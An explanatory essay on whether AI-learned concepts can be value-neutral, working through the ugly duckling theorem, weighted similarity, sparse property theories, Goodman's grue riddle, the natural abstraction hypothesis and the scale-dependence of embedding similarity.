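# Can Learned Abstractions Be Value-Neutral If All Similarity Is Weighted?

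## What is being asked, and why does it matter for AI alignment?

Classifying things means grouping them by similarity, and people with different purposes often count different similarities. A zoologist groups whales with mammals because whales suckle their young, breathe air and share an ancestry with cows and bats. A fishing crew groups whales with fish because whales live in the sea, move like fish and are caught from boats. Both groupings serve their purposes, and the zoologist and the crew can agree on every fact about whales while disagreeing about which facts matter. Some such choice is unavoidable according to the ugly duckling theorem, a result in the mathematics of classification, because if every logically possible property counts equally, every pair of distinct things is equally similar.

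AI systems now form their own groupings as they learn from data. Some researchers hope that capable systems will arrive at roughly the concepts humans use, because the structure of the world leads learners to those concepts. The theorem challenges that hope. If every useful grouping gives some properties more weight than others, something has to set the weights, and the resulting concepts may depend on what sets them. Whether a learned concept can still be "value-neutral" depends on what the phrase means, and it has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

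The whale example is also complicated. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré denies that biologists discovered that whales are not fish, which is how most people understand what they learned at school. He argues that "fish" is an everyday word for animals that form no coherent scientific group, since a shark and a salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to a lamprey. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The dominant approach to large biological groups recognises only those that contain an ancestor and all of its descendants. Mammals form such a group, but fish do not, because land vertebrates descend from fish and are not called fish. So biologists classify whales as mammals, but their taxonomy does not settle whether whales are also fish. In a 2021 thread quoted in *Reply to Nate Soares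 on Dolphins*, the alignment researcher Nate Soares pointed out that defining "fish" strictly by ancestry would make humans, frogs and birds fish along with whales.

Taylor doubts the other half of the example too. Although whalers care how whales move and flee, and whales are more like sharks and herring in these respects than like any other group, whalers hunt only whales and have no use for a category that also includes herring. This seems right about whalers, but it is less convincing for people who deal with the whole catch. For example, FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, lists whales and seals alongside krill, oysters and squid, though in a separate division.

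In 1818, a New York court had to decide whether whale oil counted as fish oil. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, state law required inspection of all fish oil to protect the public from contaminated oil, with a penalty of $25 a barrel. James Maurice, an inspector, sought the penalty from Samuel Judd, who had bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man", but the jury took 15 minutes to find for the inspector. The legislature then passed a new act that limited inspection to fish liver oil, although nothing about whales had changed.

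### Features, weights and nearness

A *feature* is any way in which things can differ, such as body length or the pitch of a call. A *predicate* is a condition that an object either meets or fails, such as "lives in the sea". Any feature can be rewritten as a set of predicates ("is longer than ten metres", "is longer than eleven metres"), so both can express the same information. A *weight* is how much a feature or predicate counts when someone compares two things.

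Four predicates are enough to show what weights do.

| Predicate | Whale | Cow | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| suckles its young | yes | yes | no |
| breathes with lungs | yes | yes | no |
| lives in the sea | yes | no | yes |
| has a streamlined body | yes | no | yes |

Score the similarity of two animals by adding up the weights of the predicates on which they agree:

s(a, b) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄

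Here each w is a weight, and each m is 1 if the animals agree on that predicate and 0 if they differ. With every weight set to 1, the whale scores 2 with both the cow and the herring. Raising the first two weights to 3 gives it a score of 6 with the cow and 2 with the herring, and raising the last two instead reverses those scores.

The tie is no more neutral than the other two results, because it depends on which rows we chose for the table. If we add "has a four-chambered heart", the cow wins 3 to 2, with every weight still at 1. Leaving that predicate out had given it a weight of zero. Choosing which predicates to list is therefore already a way of setting weights, and any printed table has to leave some possible predicates out.

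An *abstraction* is a summary that keeps some information about a system and discards the rest. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives the example of a water bottle in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but because it is solid, six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. A loose lid adds a few more. Someone picking up the bottle can ignore everything else. "Mammal" is also an abstraction. It discards an animal's size, colour and habitat, but keeps enough to make a good guess about its heart, its blood temperature and how it feeds its young.

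Those mammalian traits occur together because of shared descent. Nobody watched that descent happen, but biologists infer it because it explains why the visible traits cluster. A *latent variable* is a quantity like this, unobserved but useful for explaining or predicting what people observe.

A neural network does something similar with arithmetic. It is a program that passes its input through many layers of simple calculation, and training adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the outputs improve. (Engineers also call these numbers "weights", but in a different sense from the one used here.) Each layer turns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, into a long list of numbers, which is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. If we treat the list as the coordinates of a point, we can measure the distance between two inputs as we would between two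 towns on a map, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Inputs whose points are close together are "near", meaning that the network encodes them as alike. The farther a property moves the point, the larger its weight in the earlier sense, and a property that doesn't move the point has a weight of zero.

Researchers can examine which inputs a network places near each other. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) mapped where images cluster inside an image-recognition network. A division between animals and artefacts formed at layer 97 and persisted to the last layer, 153. In that last layer, the animals split first into mammals and non-mammals, a distinction zoologists also make.

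*Phylogenetic signal in marine mammal and bird vocalizations* (2026) used an audio model to turn the calls of 32 marine mammal species into points, then built a tree by joining the nearest species together. Textbooks first divide whales into baleen whales and toothed whales, which include dolphins. The first split in the audio tree followed the pitch of the calls instead. Low-voiced baleen whales formed one cluster and high-voiced dolphins another, and the bearded seal and harp seal were grouped with the baleen whales rather than with the other seals. This grouping reflects how the seals sound, but a biologist who took nearness in this model for kinship would be wrong about which species they are related to.

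### The hope and the worry

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth divides it into three claims: many kinds of agent will converge on similar abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans already use, and they come from the small amount of information about any piece of the world that still matters far away from it. In *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of this programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separate the claim that many minds share abstractions from the particular mathematics meant to describe them. This separation is useful because the claim could be true even if the mathematics, including Wentworth's later work on "natural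 latents", turned out to be wrong.

If AI systems learn human-like concepts on their own, two hard problems get easier. People could look inside a network and expect to find something that corresponds to "tree" or "window", rather than having to decipher unfamiliar concepts from scratch. They could also specify goals in those terms. Wentworth argues that people care about trees and windows and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields, so a good account of which abstractions are natural would greatly narrow the range of possible human values that a learner has to consider.

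Part of the case for the hypothesis is that children need very few examples to learn a concept. An image that takes a million bits to store has 2^1,000,000 possible versions, and a rule for recognising apples must assign a yes or a no to every one of them. That makes 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, which is the scale Wentworth has in mind. A learner who considered all of them equally likely would need roughly 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, whereas a baby needs one or two. So the baby must already favour some groupings over others, and natural abstractions would explain why it favours the same ones as its parents. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people on different continents independently formed recognisably the same concept of water. Both observations are weaker evidence about machines, because humans share a body plan and a brain. The paper also cautions against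 treating concepts as "out there" with fixed boundaries, since those boundaries have moved repeatedly in the history of inquiry.

Some working methods already depend on a version of this hope. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring observation that high-level concepts behave approximately like straight directions in a network's representation space. Many tools for reading and controlling networks assume this. They find the direction for a concept, then use it to detect the concept or steer the network's behaviour. The pattern is seldom as clean in realistic settings as simple theories predict, and *Concept frustration* (2026) still calls the match between human reasoning and machine representations a central challenge.

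If all similarity depends on weights, then a system's concepts depend on whoever or whatever sets those weights. For a neural network, that means some mixture of the world, the training data, the task, the network's design, and the people who chose the data, task and design. Good performance alone does not guarantee familiar concepts. Wentworth concedes that a system could behave optimally while scrambling its inputs and unscrambling its outputs, with what looks like noise in between. The expectation that real systems will not do this rests on further pressures, such as the need for strategies that survive small changes in the data. The people who inspect a network also make choices that affect what they find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a researcher who allows arbitrarily complicated translations between a network's internal numbers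 and a proposed algorithm can always find a perfect match, so finding one is no evidence about the network. The researcher has to limit the permitted translations beforehand, and the network does not determine those limits.

### Three senses of "value-neutral"

An abstraction is *neutral in weight* if it counts every possible predicate equally. The zoologist's grouping is not neutral in weight, because it gives great weight to ancestry and none to living in the sea. The fleet's grouping isn't either, and by the theorem neither is any other grouping that puts some things closer together than others. A grouping that was neutral in weight would put the whale exactly as close to the herring as to the cow or any other object.

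An abstraction is *neutral between observers* if the world or the demands of prediction fix its weights, regardless of who the observers are or what they want. "Mammal" is plausibly neutral in this sense. Ancestry is a fact about the past, so two biologists who can read genomes should recover the same tree even if one wants to protect whales and the other wants to hunt them. Wentworth makes roughly this point, saying that the evolutionary tree became the natural way to classify whales once people could read genetic code. But Wentworth adds that "fish" is still the more useful comparison for someone studying the shape of a whale's body, and that "mammal" is the better category because it serves a much broader variety of purposes. On that account, the choice of category still depends on purposes, if only on how many it serves. Dupré, in a passage that Robert A. Wilson quotes, holds that the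 best classification depends both on its purposes and on the peculiarities of the organisms, which would make most groupings only partly neutral.

Observers may also differ in what they can perceive. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems with identical goals, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Only the first forms a concept of blue. Few people would conclude that blue is a matter of opinion, since the second system never received the information. A sensible test of whether observers agree would therefore compare observers with the same access to the evidence. It is unclear how much difference in access the test should excuse, for example in the case of the audio model that put two seals among the whales.

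An abstraction is *neutral in practical values* if its weights do not depend on moral, political or practical aims. The grouping in the New York inspection law is not neutral in this sense, because it was meant to protect people who bought oil, and the legislature could redraw it by passing another act. A grouping based on what people think it wrong to eat would not be neutral either. Dupré considers that reason for keeping whales apart from fish, noting that people who happily eat tuna recoil from whale steak, but rejects it as a historical explanation because whales stopped being classed as fish long before many people minded eating them. "Mammal" seems neutral, because its weights come from descent. Taylor's view slightly complicates this, because on that view scientific explanation and prediction are interests too. But they differ in kind from wanting clean oil or a clear conscience,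 and this third sense of neutrality concerns only moral, political and practical aims.

So "mammal" can fail the first test and still pass the other two, and showing that an abstraction has weights does not show that it depends on its observer or serves anybody's practical ends. An abstraction can also fail the second test and pass the third. The audio model groups seals with whales because sound is its only input, but the grouping serves no moral or practical aim.

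People can read a network's concepts only if the network weights things in much the same way they do. The alignment hope therefore does not need neutrality in weight, although neutrality between observers would be one reason to expect similar weights. Specifying goals may require more than reading concepts does, because some of the concepts people most want to put into a goal, such as "harm", may get their weights partly from what people value.

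## What does the ugly duckling theorem prove?

The whale table left out most of what anyone could say about a whale. If we instead counted every possible predicate and gave each the same weight, every pair of distinguishable things would get the same similarity score, as the physicist and information theorist Satosi Watanabe showed in the 1960s. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's story because, counted this way, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

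### Counting every predicate

We can describe two swans and a duckling by three yes-or-no features: whether the bird is white, has a long neck, and is swimming. Swan A has all three features. Swan B is white and has a long neck but is not swimming. The duckling is swimming but is not white and does not have a long neck.

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Each combination is a complete description of a bird in terms of the three features, and each bird fits exactly one combination.

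A predicate built from these features, however complicated, sorts the eight descriptions into those that meet it and those that fail it. "Is white" admits four descriptions, "is white or swimming" admits six, and "is white, long-necked and swimming" admits one. Two phrases that admit the same descriptions count as one predicate, since listing both "is white" and "is not non-white" would count a single similarity twice. So a predicate amounts to a yes or a no for each of the eight descriptions, which makes 2⁸ = 256 predicates in all. (One of these is true of every possible bird, and one is true of none.)

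A predicate is true of Swan A if it says yes to Swan A's description. That fixes one of the eight answers and leaves the other seven free, so 2⁷ = 128 predicates are true of Swan A. For a predicate to be true of both swans, two answers must be yes and six are free, which gives 2⁶ = 64. The number for Swan A and the duckling is also 64, because the calculation uses nothing about the two birds except that their descriptions differ. Another 64 predicates are true of the first bird only, and 64 of the second only. If we measure resemblance as the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one of the two birds, every pair scores

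64 / (64 + 64 + 64) = 1/3.

The general proof has the same steps. With n mutually exclusive complete descriptions, there are 2ⁿ predicates. Each object satisfies 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, and any two distinguishable objects share 2ⁿ⁻², which is always 1/3 of the predicates that at least one of them satisfies. In the whale table, two animals also agreed when both failed a predicate. Scoring the birds that way changes the fraction to 1/2, still the same for every pair.

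Of the three raw features, the swans share two, Swan A and the duckling share one, and Swan B and the duckling share none. The counts become equal over the full list because it also contains predicates like those in the last two rows.

| Predicate | Swan A | Swan B | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| is white | yes | yes | no |
| has a long neck | yes | yes | no |
| is swimming | yes | no | yes |
| is white or swimming, but not both | no | yes | yes |
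| has a long neck or is swimming, but not both | no | yes | yes |

For any two of Swan A, Swan B and the duckling, exactly 32 of the 256 predicates are true of both and false of the third.

The last three rows of the table contain the same information as the first three, but they reverse the ranking. Someone who started with the last three as basic features, and had no word for "white", could still identify the white birds as those that meet exactly one of "is swimming" and "is white or swimming, but not both". They could recover neck length in the same way. The information in the rows therefore gives no reason to call whiteness a real feature and "white or swimming, but not both" a contrivance.

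| Predicates counted | Swan A and Swan B | Swan A and duckling | Swan B and duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first three rows | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| the last three rows | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| all 256 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The complaint about contrived predicates may well be right. If so, it is a reason to give some predicates more weight than others, and the theorem applies when there is no such reason.

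### Ways of avoiding the conclusion

Hardly anyone can believe that a raven is as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie. The philosopher Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, separates the argument for this into three premises, so that it is clear what a critic has to reject:

1. Any two distinguishable things satisfy the same number of predicates in common, and the same number separately.
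2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How much two things resemble each other depends only on how many properties they share and how many they do not.

The first premise, Watanabe's count, appears to have one weak point. There are really infinitely many predicates ("is one year old", "is two years old" and so on), so any two things share infinitely many and differ in infinitely many, and the ratio above is undefined. Philosophers usually discuss the problem in this form, which makes it seem to depend on infinity. Extending the proof to infinitely many predicates takes two further assumptions. Roughly, any infinite collection of predicates must combine into a further predicate through "and" or "or", and "and" must distribute over an infinite "or" as it does over a finite one. Blumson finds both assumptions plausible, since "is an odd number of years old" already joins infinitely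 many ages in a few words. The more decisive reply is that the finite case needs neither assumption, since the birds still tie with only eight descriptions.

The second premise looks easier to reject. Philosophers with a *sparse* conception of properties deny that every predicate corresponds to a property. On this view, there may be properties of being red and being square, but no property of being neither red nor square.

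Having fewer properties is not enough to break the tie, though. Suppose we drop every predicate that none of the three birds satisfies. The birds take up three of the eight descriptions, so we lose 32 predicates, but each bird still has 128 and each pair still shares 64. If we instead keep only the eight complete descriptions as properties, each bird has one property and no two birds share any, so every pair ties at zero.

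David Armstrong, whose account of sparse properties is among the most influential, took a position between these two. On Armstrong's account, two properties of the same thing combine to make a further property, such as being white and long-necked. There are no negative properties, and no "either-or" properties made from two others. Blumson, following an argument that John Bacon published in 1986, shows that these rules collapse:

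- Suppose Swan A has the property of being white and also the property of having a long neck. By the rule about combination, it has the property of being white and long-necked.
- Being white is logically equivalent to being "either white, or white and long-necked", because the second option adds nothing to the first.
- So whiteness is an either-or of two properties, and the ban excludes it, unless whiteness and being white and long-necked are the same property.
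- The same reasoning applies to having a long neck. Whiteness and long-neckedness can therefore both be properties of Swan A only if they are the same property.

Each thing then has at most one property, two things that differ share none, and every pair is back at zero.

The argument depends on identifying either-or properties by logical equivalence, and Armstrong could presumably reword the ban to ignore cases where one option already entails the other. Bacon seems to have thought the fault was careless wording. Blumson thinks it is more fundamental, but does not claim that every sparse theory must fail. Some sparse lists do discriminate, since the three raw features of the birds are a sparse list and they rank the pairs.

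But a sparse list, like the one in the whale table, is itself a set of weights, with 1 for every predicate on it and 0 for every other. This is true even if Armstrong's theory can be repaired. Someone who says that only some predicates express real properties is still proposing a particular weighting and giving a metaphysical reason for it.

That leaves the third premise, and it is the one Blumson gives up. Resemblance depends on the total weight of the properties that two things share and do not share, and the mere number of them doesn't matter. Blumson also proposes some rules for the weights. Each predicate has a degree of "peculiarity" p, from 0 to 1, and its weight is 1 − p. The predicate that is true of everything has a peculiarity of 1, and so no weight. For any two predicates a and b that cannot both be true of the same thing,

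p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b).

It follows that "white and long-necked" weighs at least as much as "white", which weighs at least as much as "white or long-necked". To see why the condition uses "≥" rather than "=", suppose "red" and "yellow" are equally peculiar, and so are "orange" and "purple". With an equals sign, "red or orange" would have to weigh the same as "yellow or purple", even though red things look like orange things and yellow things do not look like purple ones. The inequality allows "yellow or purple" to weigh less.

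These rules narrow down the weights but leave many choices open, including ones that produce the original tie. If every predicate has a peculiarity of 0 except the one that is true of everything, all the conditions hold, and each pair of birds shares 63 of 191 equally weighted predicates. Blumson concedes that infinity also causes trouble again. For a two-kilogram object to resemble a three-kilogram object more than a ten-kilogram one, some predicate such as "weighs between one and four kilograms" must have a positive weight. Infinitely many narrower predicates are also true of the two lighter objects, and the rules give each of these at least as much weight. The predicates the two objects share then have an infinite total weight.

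### Importance and context

So the weights do not come from logic alone. David Lewis thought they measure how natural a property objectively is. Nelson Goodman thought they measure importance, and that importance depends on who is asking.

Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) reaches the tie by a shorter route than Watanabe's proof, counting classes of things. If the universe contains only three things, any two of them are both members of exactly two classes, namely the class of those two and the class of all three. With n things, any two are both members of 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Goodman's argument assumes that every class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. Blumson works with predicates to avoid that assumption.

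Goodman then considers weighting properties by importance, and objects that importance is "a highly volatile matter". At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about where it is going and who owns it, so each would sort the same bags differently. In another example, two glasses contain colourless liquid and a third contains bright red liquid, so the first two seem more alike. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person has good reason to group the first with the third.

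Goodman concludes that similarity is of little use in philosophy. A claim that two things are similar is ambiguous unless we say in what respect. Once we do, the word "similar" is unnecessary, because "these are similar in being white" means only that both are white.

The examples establish that weights change with the person and the occasion. They are less convincing as evidence that any weighting is as good as any other once the person and the occasion are fixed. A thirsty person who sorted the glasses by colour would be making a mistake, partly because of the chemistry of hydrochloric acid.

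The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) took Goodman's criticism seriously in *Respects for Similarity* because theories of memory, learning and categorisation all rely on similarity. They replied in part that people usually combine many properties into one judgement rather than comparing things in a single respect, and that how people combine them affects the result. Calling two things "similar" without naming a respect also allows for shared properties that nobody has yet noticed, which is useful for making guesses about an unfamiliar object.

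Comparing things also constrains which respects count. To test this, Medin and colleagues asked 24 students to list the similarities and differences within pairs of drawings. Most of the sets contained an ambiguous drawing. One could be seen as having either three or four prongs, depending on whether the viewer took the last bump to be a prong or part of the base. Half the students saw it beside a drawing with exactly three prongs, and the other half saw it beside one with exactly four.

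The students mostly interpreted the ambiguous drawing to match its partner. For each ambiguous set, they listed an average of 15.75 properties that fitted the partner's interpretation and 4.86 that fitted the opposite one. They still favoured the partner's interpretation when listing differences, by 7.20 properties to 4.76. For instance, a student might write that one prong was "warped" in the ambiguous drawing, and so still treat the bump as a prong. For drawings with no ambiguity, by contrast, they listed an average of 6.25 properties that matched the partner and 19.25 that set the two apart.

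An earlier study by Amos Tversky, which Medin and colleagues describe, measured judgements of similarity directly. People chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. This was during the Cold War, so Poland probably made people think of political systems, which put Austria with Sweden. Norway probably made them think of geography, which put Austria with Hungary. Tversky could predict the shift from how a separate group had sorted the same countries.

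So Goodman was right that the weights change, but in these cases they changed predictably. However, the drawing experiment recorded which properties students mentioned and did not ask how similar they found the drawings. Both studies also describe people, who may share habits of comparison that other kinds of mind lack.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that if similarity depends on the predicates that things satisfy, and every predicate has the same weight, then all pairs of distinguishable things are equally similar. Any similarity measure that puts some pairs closer together than others therefore weights predicates unequally.

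Weighted predicates can reproduce similarity scores even if nobody used predicates to work them out. For any two complete descriptions, there is a predicate that is true of those two and nothing else. If each of these predicates gets a weight equal to its pair's similarity score, and all other predicates get a weight of zero, then the total weight of the predicates that two things share is exactly their original score. Any table of scores therefore corresponds to some set of weights, whether it comes from a zoologist, a questionnaire or a neural network, as long as the scores are not negative and are the same in both directions. If the scores differ, the weights must differ too, but the weights need not describe how anyone arrived at the scores.

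(People's judgements are not always the same in both directions. Tversky found that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. A model of such judgements needs separate weights for the features that only one of the two things has.)

One possible way around this is never to trade one respect off against another. In *objective overall resemblance*, Marshall (2025) defends a version of the view that one thing is at least as similar to x as another is only if it is at least as similar in every qualitative respect. This view doesn't require weighing colour against neck length. But it leaves many comparisons without an answer, and Marshall accepts that this may be true of most or even all things in the actual world. For example, Swan B matches Swan A in colour and neck, but the duckling matches Swan A in swimming, so neither is at least as similar to Swan A as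 the other. Even this view is not neutral in weight, because it has to restrict what counts as a respect. If all 256 predicates counted, then for any three different birds some predicates would favour each side, and no comparison would have an answer.

The theorem is a result about counting. It has no premise about what a grouping is for, so it cannot show that some weightings are better than others or that all are equally good. Medin and colleagues give the example of someone who meets an unfamiliar snake and wonders whether it is dangerous. It helps to notice that the animal looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake, but not that "snake" rhymes with "lake", even though the theorem counts both predicates equally.

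Weights can be set by a rule that makes no reference to anybody's interests, so the theorem doesn't show that they are subjective. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) represents each predicate as a computer program that produces the set of objects satisfying it, and gives a program of length L a weight of e^(−βL), where β is a number chosen in advance. When β is large, the shortest programs dominate, and the similarity of two objects depends on how short a program can produce one of them from the other. If every predicate counts equally, any two distinct objects are equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem.

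Imafuku's rule still requires someone to choose β and the programming language in which length is measured. "Is white" is short in a language with a basic term for "white" and longer in one where it has to be defined from the last three rows of the bird table. But two people who agree on β and the language will get the same unequal weights, and therefore the same similarities, whatever their practical aims.

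### Axes and scales

Most measurements are not yes-or-no, and neither are a neural network's representations. Measuring the distance between points still involves weights, even if nobody has drawn up a list of predicates, because somebody or something has to choose the axes and their scales, and these choices set the weights.

Suppose one bird is 1 metre long and weighs 5 kilograms, a second is 40 centimetres longer but weighs the same, and a third is the same length as the first but 1 kilogram heavier. In metres and kilograms, the second bird is 0.4 units from the first and the third is 1 unit away, so the second is nearer. In centimetres and kilograms, the second is 40 units away and the third is still 1 unit away, so the third is nearer, even though the birds haven't changed. Dividing each measurement by its spread across the sample would remove the dependence on units, but the distances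 would then depend on which birds were in the sample.

Stretching an axis has the same effect as adding predicates. With one length predicate at every centimetre, the first two birds differ on 40 of them, but with one at every ten centimetres, they differ on only four. Blumson (2018), in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, argues that resemblance as shared properties and resemblance as distance are logically independent. They are compatible in this simple case, because the number of properties on which two things differ satisfies the rules for a distance.

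Goodman argues that even simple qualities such as pitch have no single correct measure of similarity. He points out that middle C is closer in frequency to the D beside it than to the C an octave above, but to many listeners the two Cs sound like the same note.

A version of this problem arises in machine learning, where engineers often compare two items by the *cosine similarity* of their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns to represent an item. Cosine similarity treats two such lists as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Steck and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this measure can give arbitrary results for models that make a prediction by multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding up the products.

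A model that predicts how much a user will like a film might represent three films by the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each user by another pair. The first film then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. If we multiply the first number of every film by 3 and divide the first number of every user by 3, the changes cancel out and the model makes the same predictions. But the films become (3, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the first film now has a similarity of 0.95 with the second and 0.32 with the third. The model predicts equally well either way, so we can't use its accuracy to determine which set of similarities is right.

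*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to other transformations that change the distances in a representation but preserve all its information, and recommends that researchers rely on quantities that these transformations don't change. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from how engineers train the embeddings. If training forces every embedding to have a length of 1, nobody can freely stretch one axis, and the arbitrariness that Steck and colleagues found disappears. This is a good reason to train embeddings that way when the aim is to compare them, but it works by fixing a scale, which is a decision about weights that the engineer makes before training starts.

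## What does the grue problem add?

The ugly duckling theorem is about comparing things already described in full. A learner also has to extend patterns to things nobody has seen yet, and its choice of predicates can then turn out to be right or wrong. Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue".

### One set of emeralds, two predictions

Call a thing "early" if someone examines it before 1 January 2030, and "late" if nobody does.

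- A thing is *grue* if it is early and green, or late and blue.
- A thing is *bleen* if it is early and blue, or late and green.

Nothing changes colour under these definitions. A green emerald that a jeweller examines in 2026 is grue, and it will still be green and grue in 2040.

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is early and green, and is therefore also grue. Suppose we reason that if every emerald in a large sample has some property, then probably all emeralds have it. With "green" as the property, we conclude that all emeralds are green. With "grue", we conclude from the same stones that all emeralds are grue. The two conclusions agree about every emerald in the sample, but the next one to come out of the ground in 2030 should be green according to the first and blue according to the second. (Philosophers politely ignore the fact that "emerald" means green beryl, which makes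 all emeralds green by definition.)

A predicate is *projectible* if its past instances are good grounds for expecting further instances. Almost everyone agrees that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but it is difficult to say why. Banning "grue" would not be enough, because we can construct similar predicates for any date and any pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* compares the problem to drawing a curve through points on a graph, where many different curves pass through all the points, however many there are. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, likewise insists that a solution must cover more than this one example.

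David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions. Goodman's problem remains even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, because if all emeralds are grue, future emeralds will also resemble past ones, in being grue. As Roberts (2014) puts it in *Again With the Grue!*, our observations always contain indefinitely many patterns, and they cannot all continue.

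### How grue differs from the duckling

Grue has the same form as one of the odd predicates in the bird table, "is white or swimming, but not both". Among things that are either green or blue, "grue" means "green or late, but not both". In the duckling theorem, every pair of things comes out equally similar when all the predicates are counted. Goodman needs only two predicates, "green" and "grue", to get conflicting predictions.

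Unequal weights break the duckling theorem's tie, but they do not settle Goodman's conflict. Someone who gave "grue" a large weight and "green" a weight of zero would have usable groupings and would expect blue emeralds in 2030. The duckling theorem cannot show that this person is wrong, though observing the next emerald might. *The New Riddle of Induction* describes two observers who have seen the same emeralds and follow the same rules of inference, yet make different predictions because their basic predicates differ. Neither observer's weights are neutral. The question is whether anything independent of the observer favours one set of weights before the next emerald is seen.

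Half of the predicates true of both swans are also true of the duckling. So someone who had seen only the two swans, and gave equal weight to every predicate the swans share, would have no grounds for expecting a bird of a new description to have more of those predicates than it lacks.

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as examples of one "logico-linguistic" type of relativity and proves a theorem that covers all cases of this type.

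### Does it matter that grue mentions a date?

The most natural complaint is that "grue" has a date in its definition and "green" does not. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our words like this:

- A thing is *green* if it is early and grue, or late and bleen.
- A thing is *blue* if it is early and bleen, or late and grue.

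These are the original definitions with the words exchanged. To this speaker, "all emeralds are green" is the peculiar hypothesis, because it means that emeralds are grue if early and bleen if late. Saying that "green" is simpler doesn't help. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives Goodman's answer, that simplicity depends on the language. Program length in Imafuku's weighting rule depends on the language in the same way. Some respectable scientific concepts mention a time anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

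Goodman's reply shows that the form of the definitions cannot separate the two predicates, but the two speakers could still differ in other ways. We can tell whether a stone is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue we also need to know when someone first examined it. But that difference comes from how eyes respond to light, and we still have to assume that they will respond the same way in 2031.

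### Goodman's own answer

Goodman thought that "green" is preferable to "grue" because of its history. A predicate becomes *entrenched* when people use it to make predictions and generalisations, and people have long used "green" this way but have almost never used "grue".

Sober, in *No Model, No Inference*, finds it mysterious that this should matter, because people's frequent reliance on "green" in the past is no evidence about the colour of emeralds that nobody has dug up. Some of Goodman's defenders answer that he was describing which inferences people accept, without trying to justify them. Sober also doubts that this description is accurate.

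Brian Skyrms defends the general approach in *Bayesian Projectibility*. He wants to base present judgements of projectibility on past judgements and on how the resulting predictions turned out, and he thinks the circularity is harmless. This is better than counting how often a predicate has been used, because it takes into account whether the predictions succeeded. But every successful prediction of a green emerald so far was also a successful prediction of a grue one. We could point out that similar predicates with earlier dates have already failed, but to conclude that "grue" will fail too, we would have to project that pattern of failure.

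Entrenchment also varies between communities. Among people who had always spoken of grue and bleen, "grue" would be entrenched, so entrenchment cannot supply weights that are neutral between observers.

### What if nobody had looked?

Frank Jackson, Peter Godfrey-Smith and other philosophers appeal to what would have happened in different circumstances. The green emerald that the jeweller examined in 2026 would still have been green if nobody had examined it before 2030, but it would not have been grue, because a late green thing is bleen. Since the stone is grue only because it was examined early, a sample made up entirely of early emeralds is a poor guide to whether late ones are grue.

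A believer in grue can reply with the reverse claim that if nobody had examined the emerald before 2030, it would have been grue, and so blue. Warren (2021) argues in *Gruesome Counterfactuals* that this symmetry objection combines two different challenges.

Adina Roskies asks how we know what would have happened. Warren replies that the two sides agree about Goodman's definitions, but that claims about what would have happened are about the world. Someone who thinks a stone's colour depends on whether anyone looked at it before 2030 disagrees with us about chemistry and optics, and we can use the rest of our scientific knowledge to argue against that view.

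Christopher Dorst challenges the reply without disputing the physical facts. On the usual theory, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the imagined change occurs. Someone who thinks grue things look alike will judge a world in which the unexamined emerald is blue more similar to ours than one in which it is green. Ranking possible worlds by similarity requires weights, as ranking birds does, so the reply seems to rely on the kind of judgement it was supposed to support.

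Warren answers that such a person no longer means what we mean by "similar", so the disagreement is only verbal. Warren also argues that anyone who made predictions this way would regret it, using the example of "grue2020", which is defined with a date that has already passed. A person who had projected it would believe that all emeralds are grue2020. If a miner then finds an emerald that nobody observed before 2020, the person has to infer that it is blue, but they can see that it is green. If they switched to "grue2021", they would face the same disappointment later.

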